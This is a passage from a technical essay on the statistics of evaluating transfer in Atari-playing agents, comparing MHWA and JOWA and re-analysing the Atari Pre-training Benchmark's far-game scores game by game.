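(between-game variance) / M + (between-run variance) / MN.

The between-game variance measures how much the agent's true average (its average over unlimited runs) differs from one game to the next. The between-run variance measures how much its results differ across runs of the same game.

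Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 between games and 0.1 between runs. With five games and three runs each, the standard error of the average is

√(0.16/5 + 0.01/15) = 0.18.

| Games | Runs per game | Standard error, games held fixed | Standard error, games included |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

Going from 3 runs to 100 makes the usual interval almost six times narrower, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about performance on other games. The first term of the formula doesn't contain N, so with five games the standard error can't fall below 0.4/√5, or 0.179. Testing fifteen games once each takes the same number of runs as testing five games three times each, and is much more informative.

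Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive the same kind of formula for robots that open doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves. Their results for two robots, Spot and Stretch, show how misleading a small sample of arrangements can be. When both faced the same arrangements, Spot opened 92.7% of drawers and Stretch opened 58.1%. But Spot opened only 65.0% on one small random set and Stretch opened 70.7% on another, so a laboratory that compared those two results would have ranked Stretch above Spot.

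If the same pre-trained network plays every game, luck in pre-training adds a third term, which shrinks only when researchers repeat the pre-training.

### A steady average over unsteady games

*MHWA* gives separate held-out results for three training runs, each fine-tuned on 5,000 transitions per game. On a scale where DQN scores 1, the interquartile means (IQMs) were 0.648, 0.635 and 0.645, which the paper summarises as 0.643 ± 0.007. The same three runs varied more in Gravitar, scoring 375, 272 and 284 points. The table shows the published raw scores converted to the DQN scale, with JOWA's for comparison.

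| Game | MHWA, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | MHWA average | JOWA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gravitar | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pong | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Robotank | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Yars' Revenge | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.626 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| IQM | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.645 | 0.643 | 0.647 |

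The first run did about twice as well as the second in Gravitar but worse in Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge, and the differences nearly cancelled out, partly by luck. Within a single game, the runs typically have a standard deviation of 0.11. If luck in each game were independent, the expected standard deviation of the three runs' means would be about 0.05, but the actual figure is 0.01. Agreement that close would happen only about one time in 20, so the small spread probably understates even the uncertainty from training.

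The differences between games are larger still. MHWA's five game averages have a standard deviation of 0.35, which gives a standard error of 0.35/√5, or 0.16. These averages already reflect luck in the runs, so runs need no separate term. With only five games, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a range of 0.18 to 1.05. On another five games of this kind, MHWA might do little better than random play, or it might match DQN.

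### What the comparison with JOWA can bear

Cheng and colleagues report an IQM of 0.647 for JOWA, and the *MHWA* paper describes its own 0.643 as close to that. But the two numbers average different games, because with five games the IQM drops each agent's best and worst. For JOWA those are Yars' Revenge and Gravitar, respectively. For MHWA the worst is always Robotank, the game in which it trails JOWA by the most. JOWA leads on the mean, which includes every game.

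The median is even less stable. A smaller version of JOWA has a median of 0.715, higher than either agent in the table, because its Gravitar score is the middle one of its five. MHWA's Gravitar scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.67 across runs, so the small JOWA might well have lost that lead in another run.

JOWA's figure also comes from its best fine-tuning snapshot and is reported without any spread across runs. MHWA processed as many examples as JOWA during fine-tuning but in much larger batches, and a single MHWA run with JOWA's batch size reached 0.668. Although this comparison can't settle which agent transfers better, it supports the claim that MHWA, with about half of JOWA's parameters, reached a similar overall level on these five games. MHWA was weaker in Robotank, where its three runs scored between 9 and 12 points and JOWA scored 25.

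### Pairing the agents game by game

A game that is hard for one agent is usually hard for another, so researchers can compare two agents more precisely by subtracting one's score from the other's in each game and analysing the differences. In the order of the table, MHWA minus JOWA is +0.12, −0.08, 0.00, −0.23 and +0.01. The average difference is −0.03, with a standard error of 0.06. The standard error would have been 0.21 if the two agents had played separate sets of games with the same spread of scores.

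The paired 95% interval runs from −0.19 to +0.13, so either agent could be better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level, researchers need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

games, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Here s is 0.13, so a true difference of 0.1 would take about 14 games. Without pairing, it would take about 170 games per agent. Detecting a difference as small as the measured 0.03 would take about 120 games even with pairing, more than twice the usual Atari set.

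If each arrangement is equally hard for both robots, as Gläßer and colleagues assume, pairing removes the between-arrangement variance completely. This assumption would be too optimistic for games, because agents have different strengths. For example, MHWA's deficit in Robotank would probably remain after any number of runs, so a paired comparison still needs many games.

Pairing scores by game makes it much clearer whether JOWA's pre-training helped. The pre-trained agent outscored the same network trained from scratch on all five games, by 0.63, 0.44, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.73. The average gain is 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.74, so five games can be enough to detect an effect this large. Each figure comes from one reported score per game, so more runs would help, but the network trained from scratch scored lower despite training for ten times as many steps.

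### Leaving out one game at a time

Researchers can check how much a result depends on any one game by recomputing it with each game left out in turn. This uses scores they already have, so it needs no further training.

| Game left out | MHWA mean | JOWA mean | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.614 | 0.647 | JOWA |
| Gravitar | 0.653 | 0.725 | JOWA |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.633 | 0.655 | JOWA |
| Pong | 0.528 | 0.570 | JOWA |
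| Robotank | 0.732 | 0.716 | MHWA |
| Yars' Revenge | 0.524 | 0.569 | JOWA |

JOWA's lead depends on Robotank. Robotank is as legitimate a test as the other games and should stay in the comparison, but a paper that calls JOWA the better agent should mention this dependence.

The check can miss a result that depends on two similar games, since removing one leaves the other in place. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) compared the scores of published algorithms across the Atari set and found that Alien and Ms. Pac-Man were the most closely correlated pair. Lee and colleagues held out five games, including both of these. If the two always gave identical results, the five games would carry only as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The check should therefore remove similar games together.

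Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a stricter method. They weight the games unequally, with weights designed so that no algorithm can rank first merely because the weighting suits it. This makes the result less precise. In their study of eight algorithms, with 100 runs in each environment, the average interval was 0.18 wide, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. This method is unnecessary when one agent leads in every game, as pre-trained JOWA does over its control, because no choice of weights can reverse the order.

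### Resampling games as well as runs

The bootstrap can include the choice of games if researchers resample those too:

1. Draw M games at random from the M tested, allowing repeats.
2. For each game drawn, draw N of its runs, again allowing repeats.
3. Compute the average, or the difference between two agents on the drawn games.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

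If one network plays all the games, step 2 should draw whole networks and use the same ones in every game.

Leaving out the variation between games or between training runs can change a conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records of people and households, one effect had an interval of +0.0004 to +0.0075 when the researchers resampled only the households. When they resampled the training runs as well, the interval widened to −0.0031 to +0.0128, and they reported no effect. Researchers who test game-playing agents usually resample the runs but not the games.

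In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew samples of 268 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and ranked 173 models on each sample. Two models tie for the lead on the full set at 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples. The researchers also estimate that the winning score is 0.9 points too high, because a model can win partly by happening to suit the tasks. The exaggeration is probably larger when researchers rank several agents on five games and report the winner's score.

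This bootstrap is unreliable with very few games. With five games, each one is missing from about a third of the resamples, and a nominal 95% interval for the mean would contain the true value only about 85% of the time, even if scores followed a normal distribution. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) reports an interval of +0.13 to +0.71 from three training seeds and eight tasks but does not rely on it. Its main evidence from repeated training is that the effect had the same sign for each seed. For five held-out games, the wider interval used above for MHWA is safer, and the five individual scores should appear beside it.

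Rotating the held-out set reduces the uncertainty too. With the standard deviations in the first table, one run on each of 20 games gives a standard error of about 0.09, or somewhat more because the networks' training games overlap, compared with 0.18 for three runs on a fixed set of five. Rotation also lets researchers count how many of the 15,504 possible sets of five games would have put each agent ahead, which they can't do with a fixed split.

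### Small sets chosen to represent a larger one

Testing on all 57 Atari games takes a lot of computation, so Aitchison and colleagues used the published scores of 62 algorithms to find the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score on the full set. These were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. They predict the median with a typical error of about 10%, compared with 39% for the seven games in the first DQN paper.

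When the researchers used their five games to predict results from a paper outside their data, the error averaged 18.9% over four algorithms, and two of the four swapped places in the ranking. They suspect that the paper used different test settings. Some loss of accuracy was likely anyway, because there are roughly four million ways to choose five games, and which set works best for the 62 algorithms used will depend partly on chance. The researchers used cross-validation, which tests each prediction on algorithms left out of the fit, but choosing the set with the lowest error still slightly understates that error.

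A set of games chosen to predict a full-suite score, such as Atari-5, may not suit a transfer test, though it is a sensible way to save money when comparing learning algorithms. A game predicts the median score well if algorithms that learn it well also learn most other games well. This is little evidence about whether a network trained on other games has learned anything useful for playing that one.

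Pong is nearly useless for predicting the median because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score. In a zero-shot test, however, few agents would get near that maximum, so Pong could separate them well. Atari-5 also predicts scores poorly on games with rare rewards, where transfer might matter most. Phoenix is a near game for any agent that has trained on Demon Attack. To choose a representative set for transfer, researchers would need the held-out scores of many pre-trained agents on many games, and they would need to check the set on agents whose scores they hadn't used to choose it.

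### Games are chosen, not drawn at random

All these intervals are calculated as if the test games were a random sample from some population. But researchers picked Pong and Gravitar deliberately, and no list of all games exists to sample from, so strictly speaking, none of the intervals applies to all games.

One solution is to define a smaller population and sample from it. Bellemare and colleagues, for example, drew 50 Atari titles at random from 123. With a between-game standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for predicting the average on the other 73 would be 0.4 × √(1/50 + 1/73), or 0.07. Gläßer and colleagues do something similar with a program that generates random shelves. The claim then has a clear meaning, though it is limited to that pool or generator.

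For hand-picked games, the interval is better read as a sensitivity check. It estimates how much the average might have changed if the researchers had picked different games in a similar way. An interval that leaves out variation between games can support a claim about new games only if the agent does equally well in every game. MHWA does not, since it scored 0.14 in Robotank and 0.97 in Yars' Revenge.

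Resampling can't correct a biased selection. Lee and colleagues considered only games that DQN could learn, so even a wide interval around their average may miss the true average for harder games. But they deliberately chose different genres, and a varied set may represent the pool better than five random games would. If so, resampling exaggerates the uncertainty. They also caution against generalising too far from Atari, where all the games share the same controls and screen format.

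The usual interval is right for a claim about a fixed benchmark only, such as which algorithm learns the 26 games of Atari 100k best. A claim about transfer has to be more modest. For JOWA, the claim might be that pre-training on 15 Atari games raised the average score on five others by 0.45 on the DQN scale, given 5,000 transitions of skilled play from each of the five, and that it helped in all of them. Similar gains are plausible in other Atari games the researchers might have picked. The five scores provide no estimate of the gain in a strategy game or a 3D adventure.

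## A worked check of a far-transfer result

The Atari Pre-training Benchmark compares ways of preparing a network for games it has not played. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning from video helps most in games unlike the training games, while learning from actions or rewards mainly helps in similar ones. The benchmark dates from 2024 and doesn't show what current agents can do. It still suits a worked check because the paper gives the random floor, the reference score and every network's average raw score for each game.

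### The design

The training data came from recordings of DQN learning 50 Atari games. The researchers took 10,000 transitions from each of ten early stages in two DQN training runs, which gave 200,000 per game and 10 million in all. They used this data to pre-train a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, by several methods:

| Training data | Methods and what the network learns to do |
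|---|---|
| Single screens | CURL: match two altered copies of a screen. MAE: fill in hidden parts |
| Video | ATC: match a screen with the one three steps later. R3M: the same, while telling it apart from a still later screen. SiamMAE: fill in hidden parts of a later screen |
| Video and actions | Behavioural cloning (BC): predict the player's action. IDM: work out which action links two screens. SPR: predict what follows a series of actions |
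| Video, actions and rewards | CQL, in two versions: estimate the value of each action. Decision transformer: predict the actions that lead to a given return |

After pre-training, the researchers froze the ResNet and trained new layers on top of it separately for each test game. In the imitation test, these layers learned from 50,000 transitions, or just under an hour, of a trained agent's play. In the online test, they learned from 50,000 steps of the network's own play. Each score is an average over three runs of 100 episodes.

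The test games fall into three groups. The familiar games are the 50 training games. The ten near games are Alien, Assault, Asterix, Beam Rider, Journey Escape, Pong, Pooyan, River Raid, Seaquest and Venture, which share genres with the training games. The five far games each have their own task: arithmetic (BasicMath), firing a man from a cannon (HumanCannonball), lining up coloured tiles (Klax), a board game (Othello) and trapping an opponent with a trail (Surround). This split is better justified than most because the paper gives a reason for each group.

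### What the researchers found

Each score in the table is the average of the published interquartile means (IQMs) of the methods in that category. The "none" row is for a frozen network with random weights. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the far games use a different reference agent.

| Training data | Familiar, imitation | Near, imitation | Far, imitation | Familiar, online | Near, online | Far, online |
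|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Single screens | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Video | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Video and actions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Video, actions and rewards | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

In the imitation test, the methods that used rewards did best on familiar games, and the video methods did best on far ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that training with actions and rewards teaches a network what matters in a particular kind of game, such as where the player's ship is, and that this knowledge is of little use in a different kind. They support this with heat maps of what the networks respond to. In Space Invaders and Assault, the maps highlighted the player's ship for the networks trained with actions or rewards, but not for the video network.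 The maps fit the explanation but cover only a few screens.

The researchers also tested the networks on alternative modes of 21 training games. They took the idea from *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), which used Atari modes and difficulty settings to test transfer. The methods that used rewards performed best, as they had on the familiar games, and Kim and colleagues conclude that a new mode is not very different from the original game.

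That conclusion is reasonable for choosing a pre-training method, but it doesn't show that new modes are easy, because the networks had practice or demonstrations in each mode before they were scored. Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agent had neither and lost half its score in a new mode of Freeway.

Finally, the researchers varied the pre-training data and the network size for four methods: CURL, ATC, BC and one version of CQL. The table averages the imitation IQMs of these four methods.

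| Pre-training | Familiar | Near | Far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Only weaker play | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Only stronger play | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 1 million transitions | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 100 million transitions | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Smaller network (ResNet-18) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Data from stronger play helped on familiar games, but on far games all four methods did best with the standard mixture. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the mixture's variety, since good players tend to repeat themselves. The mixture was also more varied because it drew on ten stages of DQN's training, while the other two sets each drew on two. Kim and colleagues call the stronger set "expert", but it comes from only a fifth of the way through DQN's training.

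More data clearly helped on familiar games and had mixed effects elsewhere. The networks made 100 passes over both the 1-million and 10-million-transition sets, so the larger set also meant ten times as much training. They made ten passes over the 100-million-transition set, so the amount of training matched the standard set-up.

The larger network did better on familiar and near games. The paper describes the benefit of the larger size on far games as unclear, but the smaller network scored higher on those games with all four methods. With five games, this could be due to chance, and the far-game scores have other problems.

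### Recalculating the far-game scores

The next table gives normalised scores and means, calculated from the paper's raw average imitation scores, for the leading video method (ATC), two methods that used actions (BC and IDM) and the untrained network. The reference is a Rainbow agent that practised each game for 2 million steps.

| Game | Random play | Rainbow | ATC, raw | ATC | BC | IDM | Untrained |
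|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BasicMath | 0.13 | 3.57 | 2.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| HumanCannonball | 1.08 | 5.56 | 2.81 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Klax | 0.37 | 2,124.75 | 12.83 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Othello | −21.32 | −2.01 | −0.15 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Surround | −9.98 | −7.81 | −9.05 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Mean | | | | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
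| Published IQM | | | | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

For ATC, trimming removes the lowest-scoring game, Klax, and the highest, Othello. The published IQM of 0.54 is therefore the mean of the remaining three games, (0.79 + 0.39 + 0.43) / 3. Other methods' IQMs average different games. R3M and SiamMAE scored slightly below random play in HumanCannonball, so for them trimming mostly removes that game and keeps Klax.

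The paper also reports optimality gaps. ATC has the lowest at 0.48, just ahead of IDM at 0.49. The entries for random play and Rainbow appear to be swapped, as they are for the familiar games, so a reader who trusted them would take ATC's low gap as a sign of poor play.

### Othello: a high score for hardly playing

The untrained network does as well as the others on Othello, which seems to be every network's best game. All 12 networks in the table of far-game results scored between 1.10 and 1.11 on it.

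In Othello, a player places a piece to trap some of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. According to the Farama Foundation's *Othello*, which documents a two-player version of the Atari game, the reward for a move is the number of pieces the player gains. A move that flips five pieces earns 6 points, one for the new piece and five for the flipped ones, and the opponent loses 6. To make a move, the player steers a cursor to a legal square and presses fire, but must repeat an action for a while before the controls respond.

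The most likely explanation for the scores is that the networks hardly ever completed a move. Both sides start with two pieces, so a player who never moves stays level at 0. A random player presses enough different buttons to place some pieces, but places them badly, and the computer's replies leave it about 21 points behind.

The scores support this. Each network played 300 games, and all 12 averages were between −0.15 and 0.19. The untrained network's average of −0.0067 amounts to a net loss of two points in 300 games. If the networks had been finishing their games, the margins would have varied widely. With a standard deviation of 15 pieces, for example, an average over 300 games would have a standard error of 0.87, and 12 averages this close to zero would be extremely unlikely.

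The two-player version deducts a point from any player who waits more than ten seconds to move. Scores this close to zero suggest that the benchmark did not apply this penalty.

Rainbow, the agent that defines a normalized score of 1, averaged −2.01 in the game, which is worse than the 0 a player would get by doing nothing. Using the do-nothing score as the floor would have shown before any pre-training that the reference was below it, and the researchers would have had to find a stronger reference or leave the game out.

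Othello also affects the IQM, even though trimming usually removes its scores. They fill the top quarter, so BasicMath, usually the next highest, stays in the average. Without Othello, BasicMath would be trimmed instead, and ATC's IQM would fall from 0.54 to 0.41.

### Klax: a scale too long to show anything

In Klax, coloured tiles tumble down a ramp towards a paddle that the player controls. According to the instructions kept by Atari 2600 Nexus, players score by placing three or more tiles of the same colour in a row, in any direction. A player therefore has to catch and place several tiles correctly before earning anything. Rainbow learned to do this in 2 million steps and averaged 2,125 points. The best pre-trained network, R3M, averaged 67 points, a normalised score of 0.03.

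In Klax, R3M's raw score was five times ATC's, and BC's was three times ATC's. But the best and worst networks differ by only 0.03 on the normalised scale, so Klax has almost no influence on a mean. A comparison that counted wins in each game would give these differences as much weight as those in BasicMath, and ATC would come ninth of the 12 networks.

Surround's scale is very short. ATC's 0.43 represents less than one point, and ATC still lost by about nine. But every pre-trained network beat random play and the untrained one did not, so the game at least shows that pre-training had an effect.

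### One extra hit per game

HumanCannonball gives a point for each successful shot and ends after seven hits or seven misses. ATC averaged 2.81 hits and BC averaged 1.81. That extra hit per game accounts for 83% of ATC's advantage over BC in the mean.

The result is also weak evidence about video methods in general. Of the three, only ATC did well. SiamMAE averaged 1.05 hits and R3M 1.03, compared with 1.08 for random play.

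One lucky run could have produced ATC's HumanCannonball average, and the paper doesn't report individual runs. But the published IQM matches the mean of ATC's BasicMath, HumanCannonball and Surround averages to four decimal places. If one of the HumanCannonball runs had failed completely, trimming would have removed it in place of a Klax run, and the IQM would almost certainly differ from that mean. All three HumanCannonball runs therefore probably beat random play.

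The tests with other data and a smaller network are a better check, because each one required new pre-training.

| Pre-training | ATC, hits | BC, hits | ATC, far IQM | BC, far IQM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 2.81 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Only weaker play | 1.56 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Only stronger play | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 1 million transitions | 2.83 | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
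| 100 million transitions | 1.65 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Smaller network | 2.68 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

ATC had the higher IQM in all six set-ups, although its lead in HumanCannonball was large in three of them and small or absent in the others. In BasicMath, it led BC by between 0.22 and 0.36 in the five additional set-ups, compared with 0.04 in the main experiment. The evidence that ATC transfers better than BC to these five games is therefore stronger than it appears from the main table, although most of it comes from two of the games.

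The researchers did not include IDM in these additional tests. That is unfortunate, because IDM was ATC's closest rival.

### Leaving out one game at a time

IDM almost tied with ATC on far games, at 0.532 to 0.537. According to the paper's explanation, IDM should do worse than the video methods on these games because it learns from actions. The table shows the IQM recalculated from the game averages with each game left out in turn.

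| Game left out | ATC | IDM | BC | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | ATC, narrowly |
| BasicMath | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.28 | ATC |
| HumanCannonball | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | IDM |
| Klax | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | IDM |
| Othello | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.28 | ATC |
| Surround | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | ATC |

IDM outscored ATC in every game except HumanCannonball, so removing that game puts IDM ahead. Removing Klax also puts IDM ahead, even though the two networks scored almost the same there, because HumanCannonball then becomes the lowest-scoring game and is trimmed. With five games, removing one that hardly distinguishes the agents can change which agent has the higher IQM.

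As a group, the video methods still lead without HumanCannonball, with an average IQM of 0.68 compared with 0.65 for the methods that used actions. But a lead of 0.03 is too small to support a general conclusion about what networks should learn from.

### Treating the games as a sample

ATC's mean score on the five games is 0.54. If we treat those games as a sample of far games, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.06. ATC's average on other far games might therefore be anywhere from almost random to slightly better than Rainbow. The interval is rough because the scores are so uneven.

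Comparing the agents game by game removes much of this uncertainty. ATC's mean advantage over BC is 0.05, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.17. Its mean difference from IDM is 0.00, give or take 0.27. The video group leads the actions group by 0.03, with an interval from −0.01 to +0.07. All three intervals include zero, so we can't tell which agent or group is better on far games in general. Detecting a true difference as large as the one measured between ATC and BC would take about 26 games.

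The three runs also don't capture the uncertainty from pre-training, since the paper describes them as part of the fine-tuning and doesn't mention repeating the pre-training. ATC's results in HumanCannonball ranged from 1.41 to 2.83 hits across the six set-ups, and it is impossible to tell how much of that variation came from the changes in set-up rather than chance in pre-training.

### The online results

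When the networks were trained by playing the far games, the advantage of learning from video disappeared. The average IQM was 0.10 for both the video methods and the methods that used actions, and 0.09 for the other two categories. IDM came first at 0.16, followed by the decision transformer and CURL at 0.14. ATC came sixth at 0.08. IDM beat ATC in every game except Othello, where both again scored close to zero.

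We can infer little about the order of the methods from scores this low. ATC, BC and both versions of CQL did worse than random play in BasicMath. Fifty thousand steps may have been too few to learn these games, in which case a longer test could have produced a different order. Still, the online results do not support the claim that video is the best preparation for far games.

Kim and colleagues argue that networks that do well in one test tend to do well in the other, and report a correlation of 0.63 between the two tests on far games. This correlation depends mostly on the weakest networks. It is 0.65 for the 12 networks in the published tables, but 0.06 without the untrained network and MAE, which came last and second-to-last in both tests. Imitation scores could therefore identify a bad network, but they did not predict which of the better ones would learn most from practice.

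### Which claims hold

The results best support the claim that pre-training gives a frozen network more useful features than random weights do. All 11 pre-trained networks in the tables beat the untrained one on IQM in all six tests, a total of 66 comparisons. This consistency is convincing, even though some margins are tiny.

The paper also claims that the video networks slightly outperformed a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with nothing frozen. This claim is less certain because the tables give scores for such a control only for the smaller ResNet-18. That control scored 0.25 on familiar games, compared with 0.18 for the best pre-trained network of the same size. On near games it scored 0.16, level with ATC and just below BC at 0.17. The pre-trained networks were at a disadvantage because they stayed frozen, but anyone who wants the best-playing agent would still need to know how the control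 did on far games. The online control is also weak, since a much smaller three-layer network often beat the ResNet-50 when both started from scratch.

The claim that rewards help on familiar games is well supported. The two CQL networks came first and second in both tests, and the set of 50 games is large enough that no single game is likely to explain that ranking.

The evidence for the claims about near games is more mixed. Adding actions helped in the imitation test but made almost no difference online. The paper says the methods using rewards fell behind the video methods on near games, but in its tables they scored higher in the imitation test, 0.20 to 0.16, and practically tied online.

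The far-game results don't show the contrast drawn in the broadest claim, between "task-agnostic" learning, from screens and video, and "task-specific" learning, from actions and rewards. In the imitation test, the five task-agnostic methods have an average IQM of 0.43 and the six task-specific ones 0.44. The video methods did well, but the methods trained on single screens did worst. Every network trained with actions and rewards scored far above the untrained one, so it is also too strong to suggest that they harm transfer. The results support a narrower claim, that in the imitation test video methods did slightly better on average than the others on these five games.

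Other choices of games could have favoured other methods too. Kim and colleagues found that the two methods that fill in hidden parts of the screen, MAE and SiamMAE, did comparatively well in games with large objects and poorly in games with tiny ones. They suspect this is because hiding part of the screen often covers a tiny object completely. SiamMAE would probably have ranked higher if most of the test games had large objects.

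### A better test

Adding far games would be the most useful change. The benchmark uses 65 titles, and Bellemare and colleagues already had 123 eligible ones to choose from in 2012. Each new test game needs only a reference agent and fine-tuning, not new pre-training. The project's repository, dojeon-ai's *Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB)*, includes the trained weights, so other researchers could test the original networks on more games.

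Before scoring any network on a new game, the researchers should measure the scores from random play, doing nothing and repeating the single best action. They should keep the game only if the reference agent clearly beats all three. This rule would have excluded Othello under the scoring used. For Klax, they could keep the reference agent but give the networks more practice, testing them at several budgets up to the 2 million steps Rainbow had. If the networks still scored close to zero, that would be a finding about transfer rather than a possible result of stopping practice too soon.

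To test whether video is the reason for ATC's success, the researchers should pre-train at least ATC, BC and IDM several times each on the same data, compare the methods game by game, and publish every run. Each test should also include two more versions of the network, one pre-trained and then fully fine-tuned, and one trained from scratch. Comparing those two would show whether pre-training helps when nothing is frozen, which is how most people would use the network.

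Holding out one genre at a time would make the test depend less on five unusual games, because a maze game is a far game for a network that has never seen a maze. Each held-out genre would require new pre-training, so starting with only two or three methods would be sensible.
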